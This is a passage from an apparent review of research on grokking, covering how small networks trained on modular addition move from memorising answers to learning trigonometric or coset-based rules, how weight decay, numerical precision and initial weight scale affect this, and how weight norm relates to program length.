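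Four more networks, trained from other random weights, used the same procedure with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed from run to run. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the choice for a simpler two-layer network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. Each hidden unit starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. The frequency that starts strongest, and whose input and output waves are best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others until it dominates the unit. In their experiments on addition modulo 23, the 512 units together covered all 11 possible frequencies. They ran most of these experiments on the complete table, without a test set, so the results explain the choice of frequencies better than the delay.

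It is less clear why gradient training arrives at waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find waves even though a network can represent modular addition with them. The paper derives the dominant frequencies from statistics of the training data.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the trained network used, they looked for them at earlier stages of training with two measures. The restricted loss keeps only these key frequencies in the scores, so it is low when the rule works by itself. The excluded loss removes them and tests the network on its training data, so it is low when the network can answer from memory.

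For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorises. The excluded loss falls along with the training loss, and the restricted loss stays high. From step 1,400 to step 9,400, the circuit for the rule forms. The network depends more and more on the key frequencies for its training answers, and the sum of its squared weights falls. Neither the training loss nor the test loss shows any of this. During cleanup, from step 9,400 to step 14,000, weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution, the weights shrink sharply and the test loss drops.

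The sudden jump in test accuracy therefore comes at the end of a gradual process. The network had largely learned the rule before the jump, but the remains of the memorised solution still caused wrong answers to unseen questions. In all five runs the network had finished memorising by about step 1,400, while the later phases varied in length.

These measures work only with hindsight. Researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions of the network, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. Nanda's team could follow the rule as it formed, but had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

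### Why the rule replaces the memorised answers

Both solutions answer the training questions correctly, so training accuracy doesn't explain why the network moves from one to the other. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation based on the size of the weights. The loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, but this usually requires larger weights, and weight decay makes them smaller. The paper calls a circuit efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers with a small weight norm. If the rule circuit is more efficient than the memorising circuit, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the first and weakening the second.

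Their model makes this precise. It adds the scores of a generalising circuit with strength w_G and a memorising circuit with strength w_M. At strength 1, both give the same scores on the training data, but they need weights of norm P_G and P_M. Multiplying every weight by a number s in a stack of κ ReLU layers without constant terms multiplies the output by s to the power κ. A circuit of strength w therefore has norm w^(1/κ) P, and the total loss is

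L(w_G + w_M) + (α/2) (w_G^(2/κ) P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) P_M²),

where α is the strength of the weight decay. The first term depends only on the sum of the two strengths. For any given sum, the best division is the one with the smallest penalty. If κ is less than 2, that is

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2−κ)).

If κ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit gets all the strength. In the team's simulation, κ is 1.2 and the memorising circuit needs twice the norm. The exponent is therefore 3, so the circuit for the rule is eight times as strong.

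The generalising circuit's greater efficiency explains why the network ends up using it, but not why the change is delayed. To reproduce grokking, the simulation also needs the generalising circuit to grow slowly at first. If it grows as fast as the memorising circuit, test loss falls with training loss. If it is less efficient than the memorising circuit, test loss never falls. Varma and colleagues do not explain why real networks learn the rule more slowly.

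### The critical dataset size

The efficiency of memorising should depend on the amount of data. A network that has the rule already answers a new training example correctly, so P_G stays the same. A network that memorises has to change its weights to store the example, so P_M grows with the number of examples D. With only a handful of examples, memorising is probably cheaper. At some point the two costs must cross, provided the task has enough possible questions. Varma and colleagues call this point the critical dataset size, D_crit, where

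P_M(D_crit) = P_G.

Suppose, for illustration, that the squared norm for memorising is proportional to the number of examples, so that P_M² = cD. Then D_crit = P_G²/c, and for κ = 1.2 the ratio of strengths becomes (D/D_crit)^1.5. The rule's circuit is eight times as strong as the memorising circuit at four times the critical number of examples, and one-eighth as strong at a quarter of that number. Neither formula contains α, the strength of weight decay, so in this model stronger weight decay does not move the threshold.

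Varma and colleagues tested the underlying assumption on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorising, they trained networks on random answers, for which no rule exists. The norm these networks needed to reach a given score rose with the number of examples, but it did not rise in networks that used almost only the trigonometric procedure. The required norm varied a lot between runs, however, and a few memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some that used the rule.

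The theory also predicted that a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising if training continues on fewer than D_crit examples. Nobody had reported this effect, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole table until they answered everything correctly, then continued with subsets of 390 to 1,494 examples. On the smaller subsets, accuracy on the full task collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Networks often lose old skills when they learn from new data, but here the researchers had only removed examples. The final accuracy hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Ungrokking also occurred on many of the nine other tasks they tried.

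Near the threshold, the two circuits might end up about equally strong, so that the network answers only some of the unseen questions correctly. The theory allows this outcome, called semi-grokking, but does not require it. Out of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six ended with clearly partial accuracy. Others had partial accuracy only for a while, including one with 1,532 examples that stayed at about 55 per cent for ten million steps and then rose to 100 per cent.

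### What the efficiency account leaves open

The successful predictions of unknown effects make it likely that efficiency is part of the explanation. But the threshold, D_crit, is not a fixed property of the task, and Varma and colleagues accept that it is an oversimplification. Networks that started from the rule still reached about 70 per cent accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000. On small datasets, the networks that started from the rule also reached a lower training loss, which shows that a network may fail to find a solution with lower loss even when one exists.

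An earlier result also fits the account less well. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 30 per cent of the table for addition modulo 53, about 840 examples. The networks did not generalise with the usual weight decay, but they did with five times as much. If weight decay does not move the threshold, the networks with less of it should have generalised eventually. Perhaps they needed more training than they were given.

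Weight decay cannot be the whole cause either, since the million-step run on division used none. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has an implicit bias with a similar effect. Their account also assumes that the task has two groups of solutions with nothing in between. A moderately efficient set of heuristics that covers much of the task would fall in between, and improvement might then be gradual. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed.

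Delayed generalisation does not by itself indicate that a network has found an algorithm. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) controlled the size of the weights to produce it on images, text and molecules, and to remove it on algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found delayed generalisation even in linear regression, which has no competing circuits. The claim that networks learn a rule for modular addition depends on analysing their weights and on the ablations.

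### Clocks and pizzas

Similar networks may learn different rules for the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the procedure described above the clock, because it adds angles as people do when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at ten ends at one. The clock requires multiplication, which attention provides. When Zhong's team held attention constant, their networks for addition modulo 59 learned a different procedure, called the pizza.

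A pizza network places both numbers on a circle but then takes the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line, much like finding the right pair of opposite pizza slices. Absolute values are enough for this, and ReLU units compute them easily. The score for an answer c is approximately

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

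The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The distance is close to zero when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. For 3 and 6 modulo 7, the distance is only 0.22 at k = 1 but 0.90 at k = 2, so a second circle can compensate when the first is weak. A trained pizza network needed more than one circle. It answered 32.8 per cent of questions correctly with one and 91.4 per cent with three, while a clock network reached 100 per cent with three.

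Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one procedure to the other by gradually replacing constant attention with learned attention. The change was abrupt and came later in wider networks. Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that answered every validation question correctly, only 34 per cent passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Of those with two to four layers, 6 to 12 per cent did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. Nanda's team, by contrast, found a version of the trigonometric procedure in every network that had generalised with weight decay, so the result depends on which architectures and settings researchers examine.

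In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two procedures. They re-examined a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong's team, grouping the hidden units by frequency. In both networks, the signals arriving at each group formed the same flat disc of midpoints, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

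Moisescu-Pareja's team compared the signals that enter the hidden units, whereas much of Zhong's evidence comes from the final scores. Those scores depended strongly on the difference a − b in the pizza network and much less in the clock network. Two networks can start with the same midpoints and process them differently, so the newer result corrects the description of the intermediate steps, but the outputs still differ.

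### One algorithm or several?

A similar dispute concerns other groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements and can always be undone, such as the numbers modulo 113 with addition, or the permutations of five objects with composition. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a procedure for every finite group. It represents each element by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the procedure is the trigonometric one. They reported that networks consistently learn this kind of solution, although which matrices they learn, and in what order, varies arbitrarily between networks.

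Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, analysed networks trained to combine permutations and concluded that they use a different procedure, based on cosets. A smaller group inside a group divides it into equal-sized blocks called cosets. For example, of the 120 permutations of five objects, the 24 that move the first object to third place form a coset. A network can find the answer by working out which cosets contain it. Power's team had already noticed that the output weights of their permutation network clustered by coset.

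McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, side with the coset account and extend it to addition. They base their explanation on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder defines a coset, and the answer is the number in both cosets. A prime modulus such as 113 has no useful cosets, so the paper introduces approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. In the example of 3 + 6 modulo 7, the scores at k = 1 are positive only for 1, 2 and 3, and at k = 2 only for 2, 5 and 6. The only number in both sets is 2.

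The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus n. McCracken and colleagues prove that m random frequencies put the right answer ahead of every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, four frequencies are enough to give a 50% chance of a lead of one tenth of the maximum score, and six are enough for a modulus ten times as large. In experiments with many moduli, the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. For modulus 66, which does have exact cosets, the networks tended to learn frequencies that match them.

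This unifies the earlier findings but loses some detail. The proposed algorithm is a template that clocks and pizzas implement differently, just as two programs can implement the same search method with different data structures. The team tested it on modular addition and relies on the work of Stander and Yu for permutations, so most other groups remain untested. The team also cannot explain why networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number learn every possible frequency, while networks with an extra layer or a trainable embedding learn only a handful.

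All these descriptions blur the distinction between an algorithm and a set of heuristics. A single circle in a pizza network gives the right answer about a third of the time, and the network becomes reliable by adding up several of these partial answers. The whole is an algorithm because every circle follows the same formula with a different frequency k. Specifying which five of the 56 possible frequencies the network uses takes about 22 bits, so the complete procedure still has a short description.

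## When is weight decay needed for a network to find the rule?

Weight decay can explain why a network replaces memorised answers with a more compact rule, but Power and colleagues saw a network learn division without it. Other networks, such as those that Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of the addition table, found the rule only with regularisation. Whether a network finds the rule also depends on how much of the table it sees, how large its initial weights are, which loss it minimises and how precisely the computer stores numbers.

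### Too little and too much

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 with 20 per cent of the pairs and varied the strength of weight decay, λ. They made three runs of up to 400,000 steps at each setting. The delay is the number of steps between reaching 99 per cent accuracy on the training pairs and reaching it on the others. A multilayer perceptron with four hidden layers gave these results:

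| λ | Runs that generalised | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 | – |

With the weakest weight decay, the networks memorised the training pairs but did not generalise. With weight decay (λ) at 0.002 or above, they did not fit the training pairs within 60,000 steps. This upper limit depends on other settings. In a narrower network with a lower learning rate and λ = 0.002, none of the five runs with GELU units generalised, but two of five with ReLU units and three of five with tanh units did.

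A transformer succeeded over a much wider range of weight decay. It failed at λ = 0.01 but succeeded in every run from 0.1 to 5. The average delay fell from about 203,000 steps at 0.1 to 35,000 at 0.5, with no steady improvement after that. Manir and Rupa name 5 as the best value because its first three runs averaged 24,000 steps, but with five runs each, λ = 1 and λ = 5 both averaged 50,800.

### Fast fitting, then slow shrinking

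Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, explain the delay by two processes that run at different speeds. They treat training as a continuous movement of the weights w:

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw,

where F is the training loss. At first the slope of the loss is steep and a small λ hardly matters, so the weights move almost as they would without weight decay until they fit the data. In a large network, the settings that fit form a continuous surface. On this surface ∇F is zero, which leaves weight decay as the only force. If weight decay pulls the weights off the surface, the loss pushes them back, so they slide along it towards smaller norms. This movement becomes noticeable at a time of about 1/λ.

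The earlier model with two weights, trained only on the input (1, 2) with the answer 2, shows both stages. From a start at (2, −1), gradient descent alone ends at (2.4, −0.2). This differs from the fit with the smallest norm, (0.4, 0.8), by (2, −1), which has no effect on the training output. With a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, the training error halves at every step. Weight decay with λ = 0.01 shrinks the unnecessary part (2, −1) by only 0.1 per cent per step. After ten steps the model fits its example almost exactly, but it still outputs 2.38 for the new input (1, 0). That output falls to 1.39 after 700 steps and 0.41 after 5,000, while the training output hardly changes.

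Whether the later output is better depends on the task. If the true rule is to copy the second input, the right answer for (1, 0) is 0, so the slow stage removes most, but not all, of the error. Boursier and colleagues prove that the norm falls, which doesn't guarantee that test error falls too.

Their theorem also doesn't cover the usual experiments on modular addition, because it assumes a smooth loss and weights that would settle without weight decay. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for choosing among answers, a network that gets everything right can always lower its loss by increasing its weights, so the weights never settle. For squared error, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, prove that gradient descent with weight decay comes close to the lowest possible training loss in a broad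 family of networks. They also derive a condition under which generalisation is delayed: the training error becomes small before the function's oscillations between training points die down.

### Predicting the delay

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, calculates how long the slow stage lasts when the output is a linear function of the weights. The calculation includes momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. The number of steps is approximately

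((1 − β) / (ηλ)) × ln(A/ε),

where η is the learning rate, A is the initial size of the part that affects only unseen inputs, and ε is the size at which it no longer matters. Halving either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles the wait. The formula assumes that the pull of weight decay passes through the momentum term. If the optimiser shrinks the weights separately, the factor (1 − β) disappears, and the wait is ten times as long for β = 0.9. Kim confirmed this difference only in the linear model.

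To test the linear theory on a real network, Kim trained a small multilayer perceptron with squared error on addition modulo 17, using 55 per cent of the pairs and initial weights five times their usual size. In a typical run, training accuracy reached 100 per cent after about 400 steps, and test accuracy passed 90 per cent after about 10,500. Kim tried 27 combinations of η, λ and β. Among the runs that reached 90 per cent test accuracy in the time allowed, the number of steps grew almost exactly in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ). All runs shared the same initial weights and training pairs, so the result needs repeating with others. The linear theory was only partly right about the mechanism, because the unnecessary part of the weights, measured along fixed directions, shrank several times more slowly than predicted. Kim attributes this to features that changed during training.

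The formula also fits the multilayer perceptrons of Manir and Rupa, if their optimiser passed weight decay through the momentum term, as standard versions of SGD do. With η = 0.03 and β = 0.9, the unit of time (1 − β)/(ηλ) is 33,333 steps at λ = 0.0001 and 3,333 steps at λ = 0.001. The average delays at λ = 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001 were 6.6, 6.8 and 7.6 units. With a similar delay in these units, the networks with λ = 0.00001 would have needed more than two million steps. The experiment stopped at 400,000, so they may just have needed more time. The same could be true of the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 53.

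The transformer followed the formula only for λ between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, stronger weight decay no longer shortened the delay, so something other than shrinking weights probably determined how long it lasted. At λ = 0 the formula predicts an infinite delay, and Kim says the theory does not explain networks that generalise without weight decay.

### From small weights to low rank

Weight decay can also simplify the structure of a network. When a network multiplies the weight matrices of two layers, an L2 penalty on the weights lowers the rank of the product, which is the number of independent patterns needed to build its rows. The simplest case is a product m = uv of two single weights. The smallest value of ½(u² + v²) that gives this product is |m|, reached when u and v are equally large. Penalising the squares of the two weights is therefore like placing an L1 penalty on their product,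 and L1 penalties tend to set values exactly to zero. For two matrices U and V with the product M, the smallest possible value of half the sum of their squared entries is the sum of the singular values of M, which give the strength of each pattern.

Boursier and colleagues demonstrated this by hiding half the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3. They fitted the visible entries with the product of two matrices that allowed a rank of up to 10, with weight decay λ = 0.001. The training error soon fell almost to zero, but the product had too many large singular values and got the hidden entries wrong. Much later, all but three singular values decayed, and the product matched the original matrix.

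Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, found that networks trained on modular addition usually answered unseen questions correctly before their embeddings settled into a clear low-dimensional shape. They attribute the later change to weight decay. Weight decay may therefore matter more for the circles that researchers find in trained networks than for correct answers. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, also relates grokking to how singular values behave during training.

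### Generalising without weight decay

Hwang and Park trained a two-layer perceptron on 80 per cent of the pairs in modular addition, without weight decay, and it reached perfect test accuracy. They argue that networks generalise by learning the symmetries of a task, which for addition are commutativity (a + b = b + a) and associativity ((a + b) + c = a + (b + c)). They measured how far a network violates these symmetries by comparing its predictions for questions that should have the same answer. Over 20 runs per task, networks reached perfect test accuracy once this measure had fallen below a fairly consistent level.

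Such symmetries are very useful when the training set is large. A network that has learned only that order does not matter can answer a held-out question whenever it has memorised the reversed one. That covers about 80 per cent of held-out questions when 80 per cent of the pairs are in training, and about 20 per cent when 20 per cent are. The basic network in Manir and Rupa's study adds the embeddings of its two inputs, so it treats 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as the same question. This probably explains why it scored 19.9 per cent on held-out pairs during the wait. They describe that score as near chance, but guessing among 97 answers would score about 1 per cent. Perfect accuracy requires more than this shortcut, but the shortcut leaves a much smaller share of held-out questions unanswered when the training set is large.

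Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) studied shallow networks whose units square their input. Regularisation made these networks generalise sooner. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, cite the paper among those arguing that shallow networks trained on squared error can generalise without regularisation. The weight norms in Gromov's networks began to grow when generalisation started, whereas a theory based on shrinking weights would predict a fall. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2024) produced delayed generalisation with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, as Leon (2026) recounts in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*. Kumar and colleagues explain the delay by features that start out poorly suited to the task and improve slowly.

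These findings seem to contradict Boursier and colleagues, who know of no way to get delayed generalisation in regression without weight decay, but the two positions are probably compatible. Gradient descent on squared error stops at the first exact fit, so without weight decay nothing would change the network after that. But a network can choose the right answer to every training question before its squared error reaches zero, because the right answer only needs the highest score. Reducing the remaining error can still improve the features.

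### The bias that remains

Even without weight decay, gradient descent is biased towards small weights in linear regression if it starts from zero, and towards large margins with cross-entropy loss. The margin m is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score. If there is only one wrong answer, the loss on an example is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), or about e⁻ᵐ when m is large.

Suppose that two solutions have the same weight norm and fit all the training data, but their smallest margins are 0.2 and 0.1. Scaling up the weights multiplies both margins by the same factor. When that factor is 50, the margins are 10 and 5, and the solution with the smaller margin has about 150 times the loss. When the factor is 100, the ratio is about 22,000. As the weights grow, the loss therefore depends increasingly on the smallest margin, and training moves towards the solution with the largest margin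 for its norm. This solution also needs the smallest norm to reach a given margin, so weight decay would favour it too. Boursier and colleagues credit Lyu and Li (2019) with proving that training comes to behave this way in networks where scaling the weights scales the output in a regular way.

For modular addition, this preference points towards the trigonometric rule. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about wide networks with one hidden layer of squaring units. If the training set is the complete addition table, each unit uses a single frequency in the network with the largest margin relative to a particular norm. The theorem does not predict when training will find this network.

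The wait can be very long because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. When the margin rises from 10 to 20, the gradient becomes about 22,000 times smaller. Prieto and colleagues found that, once a network had fitted its data, the remaining gradient mostly pointed in a direction that scales up all the scores without changing any answers. They built an optimiser that removes this part of the gradient, and networks trained with it generalised without the usual delay.

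### When rounding errors stop training

As the margin m grows, the computer eventually rounds the right answer's probability to exactly 1, which makes the gradient on that answer's score zero. The softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). With the usual 32-bit numbers, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 leaves exactly 1, so the gradient becomes zero once m exceeds about 16.6. The limit is about 5.5 for the 16-bit format bf16 and 36.7 for 64-bit numbers. Prieto and colleagues call this effect softmax collapse.

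They trained a perceptron with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when collapse began. Collapse came later with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. When they trained on 40 per cent of the pairs, collapse came before test accuracy improved at all, even with 64-bit numbers. In a separate test, they set the gradients for the right answers to zero, and generalisation stopped in much the same way.

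Their remedy, StableMax, replaces eˣ in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly: x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With it, the same kind of network learned the rule from 40 per cent of the pairs without weight decay, while its weight norm rose substantially. Networks can therefore generalise without their weights shrinking. Manir and Rupa had suggested that networks generalise once their weights fall below a characteristic size, because five networks of the same width had similar norms at the transition although their delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. The StableMax result means that this pattern holds at most for networks trained with weight decay.

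StableMax does not isolate the effect of the rounding error, because it also changes the loss so that gradients fade much more slowly as the margin m grows. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) provide a cleaner test in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. The standard calculation of the gradient on the right answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1. They compute it as −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is mathematically identical but does not round to zero at the same point. On the task a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, a network with the standard calculation reached 61 per cent test accuracy before a sudden jump in its weights cut this to 23 per cent. With the corrected calculation, accuracy kept rising to 85 per cent.

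The jump occurs because the optimiser Adam divides each gradient by a running average of the gradient's recent size. While the margins are above the limit, the gradients nearly vanish and this average shrinks. When a few examples fall back below the limit, their gradients return, and dividing them by the now tiny average produces a huge step. Such jumps can also harm networks with weight decay. On addition modulo 31 with λ = 1, average test accuracy was 94 per cent with the standard calculation and 100 per cent with the corrected one.

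Weight decay itself limits the margin, which otherwise keeps rising. Barron and colleagues calculate that under AdamW the margin stops growing near ln(1/ε), where ε is now a small constant that AdamW adds to the running average to avoid dividing by zero. The usual ε of 10⁻⁸ gives a margin of about 18.4, just above the limit for 32-bit numbers. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the margin settles near 16.1 and standard cross-entropy trains without the jumps.

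Rounding errors therefore explain some of the failures without weight decay. It is less certain that they explain the failures Nanda and colleagues saw, because Barron and colleagues report that those networks already used 64-bit numbers in this calculation. But higher precision only postpones the collapse, so the collapse could still have ended training before the networks found the rule.

### The size of the initial weights

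A network with large initial weights can easily fit its training examples without learning useful features, because a small relative change in each weight changes the outputs a lot. Its features then stay close to their random starting values, which researchers call lazy training. Lyu and colleagues (2023) proved that a network with large initial weights and weak weight decay first behaves like a fixed-feature predictor and later switches to one with a large margin. According to Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's summary of the result, the switch comes after a time of order (ln α)/λ, where α is the initial scale of the weights and λ is the strength of weight decay.

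The logarithm appears because weight decay shrinks the weights exponentially. If nothing else changes them, weights that start at size α have size αe^(−λt) at time t, so they reach size 1 at t = (ln α)/λ. Raising α from 10 to 100 doubles this time, and so does halving λ. Boursier and colleagues also say that in Lyu and colleagues' work, the switch tended to be less sharp and come much later without weight decay.

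Kumar and Sankaranarayanan observed the slow stage in 20 networks that started with a large first layer and trained with weight decay on addition modulo 31. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, every training answer stayed correct and the training loss varied by less than 8 per cent, but accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent. They also periodically fitted a separate output layer to the training pairs, using the network's current features. This layer passed 90 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network did, so the features were good enough for accurate predictions before the network's own output layer could produce them.

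The size of the initial weights can also change which solution the optimiser finds. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) discusses diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient of a linear model is built from the weights of two layers. If the weights start very close to zero, gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest L1 norm, which has few non-zero coefficients. With other starting sizes, it finds a fit closer to the one with the smallest L2 norm.

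Reducing a norm helps only if the norm suits the task. Kur and colleagues prove that the choice of norm matters in a regression problem with far more features than examples, where most of the true coefficients are zero. They blend the L1 norm with another norm and adjust the blend gradually. At a critical point, the fit with the smallest blended norm switches from recovering the true coefficients to doing no better than a model that always outputs zero, although the training error is negligible on both sides of that point.

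The table lists the reported outcomes by condition. A dash marks a condition that the researchers did not single out.

| Study | Task and share of pairs in training | Weight decay | Initial weights | Loss and precision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Division mod 97, 50% | None | – | Cross-entropy | Generalised after nearly a million steps |
| Manir and Rupa, perceptron | Addition mod 97, 20% | 0.00001 | – | Cross-entropy | Memorised only, in 400,000 steps |
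| Manir and Rupa, perceptron | Addition mod 97, 20% | 0.0001 to 0.001 | – | Cross-entropy | Generalised, sooner with stronger decay |
| Manir and Rupa, perceptron | Addition mod 97, 20% | 0.002 or more | – | Cross-entropy | Did not fit the training pairs in 60,000 steps |
| Kim | Addition mod 17, 55% | 0.0001 to 0.0003 | Five times usual size | Squared error | Delay proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ) |
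| Lyu and colleagues (theory) | – | Weak | Large, of scale α | – | Switch after a time of order (ln α)/λ |
| Kumar and Sankaranarayanan | Addition mod 31 | Yes | Large first layer | Cross-entropy | Over 90% while training loss was nearly flat |
| Hwang and Park | Modular addition, 80% | None | – | – | Perfect test accuracy |
| Prieto and colleagues | Addition mod 113, 40% | None | – | Cross-entropy, 32-bit or 64-bit | No better than chance |
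| Prieto and colleagues | Addition mod 113, more than 40% | None | – | Cross-entropy, 32-bit or 64-bit | Improved until softmax collapse, which came later in 64-bit |
| Prieto and colleagues | Addition mod 113, 40% | None | – | StableMax | Generalised while the weight norm rose |
| Barron and colleagues | a² + b² mod 97 | None | – | Standard cross-entropy, 32-bit | Rose to 61%, then fell to 23% |
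| Barron and colleagues | a² + b² mod 97 | None | – | Corrected cross-entropy, 32-bit | Rose to 85% |
| Barron and colleagues | Addition mod 31 | 1 | – | Cross-entropy, 32-bit | 94% with the standard calculation, 100% with the corrected one |

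## Does a small weight norm amount to a short program?

Weight decay often causes a network trained on modular addition to stop memorising answers and learn the rule, which has a short description. If small weights corresponded to short programs in general, weight decay would amount to a search for short programs and should help on any task that a short program can solve. Theorists have proved several results of this kind, but the results use different definitions of "short".

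### Training as a search for programs

According to the program-synthesis hypothesis, deep learning works because training searches for simple programs that explain the data. Supporters call a solution a program if it is made of simple pieces that each work on only a few inputs, as a logic gate does. Without this limit, a single piece could be a lookup table for the whole input. Supporters think the search covers almost every function that a computer can calculate efficiently and is guided by a preference for simplicity. They see gradient training as a practical way to reach solutions similar to those of Solomonoff induction.

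The trigonometric rule for modular addition is the clearest example. Supporters also point to the image classifier InceptionV1, in which researchers found units that detect cars by combining the outputs of units for windows, car bodies and wheels. Less direct evidence comes from networks that can memorise randomly labelled photographs but generalise well when the labels are real. A search for the simplest program would produce this pattern, because real labels, unlike random ones, have a fairly short explanation.

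Most trained networks look much messier than these examples. Supporters reply that researchers may be examining them at the wrong level. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running arcade games. The chip was certainly running a program, but disabling single transistors and watching the effects did not reveal how it worked. The reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a messy network is then evidence neither for nor against it.

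Supporters of the hypothesis also acknowledge two gaps in it. One is that it is unclear what it means for a network to contain a program, since programs are discrete and weights vary continuously. The network's outputs do not identify its program, because a rule and a complete lookup table of its results give the same outputs. Dividing the possible weight settings into regions, one for each program, does not work either, because the network's behaviour changes gradually as the weights change, and no particular point marks the switch from one program to another.

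It is also unclear how training could find and favour short programs, since program length does not appear in the loss. Even the faster approximations to Solomonoff induction take exponential time, while gradient descent uses only the local slope of the loss. The weight norm is a promising link between training and program length because it is easy to compute and ordinary training often penalises it.

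### From small weights to a short program

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves the closest match so far between weights and programs. The theorem is about looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, gaining one position of working memory each time, until they output a stop signal. With no limit on the number of repetitions, they can run any program. The theorem requires every weight to be a multiple of a fixed step δ and no larger than a fixed maximum, because otherwise a single weight could store a whole program in its digits.

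The theorem compares the smallest norm of any such network that computes a function f with the function's Kolmogorov complexity K(f):

min Σ|θᵢ|ᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The θᵢ are the weights. With p = 1 the sum is the L1 norm, and with p = 2 it is the squared L2 norm. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

A weight of zero adds nothing to the left-hand side, a weight of δ or −δ adds 1, and any weight of larger magnitude adds more. Because the step δ is fixed, a network with a small norm has few non-zero weights.

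Half of the proof shows that such a network has a short description. Suppose it has N non-zero weights. Units with no non-zero incoming weights do nothing, so we can remove them. At most about N units remain, and each weight matrix has at most about N rows and N columns. A program can then reproduce the network from the number of non-zero weights in each row and the column and value of each of those weights. A column number takes log₂ N bits. Everything else, including the code that simulates the transformer, adds at most a number of bits proportional to the norm.

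For example, with 65,536 non-zero weights, each column number takes 16 bits, so the list of columns takes 65,536 × 16 = 2²⁰ bits, or 128 kilobytes, no matter how many zero weights the network has.

This half of the proof hardly depends on the loop. A small norm implies a short program for any network with fixed-precision weights in which idle units can be removed. The loop matters for the other half, which shows that every short program can be implemented by a network with a small norm.

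### Hiding a program in a pattern of zeros

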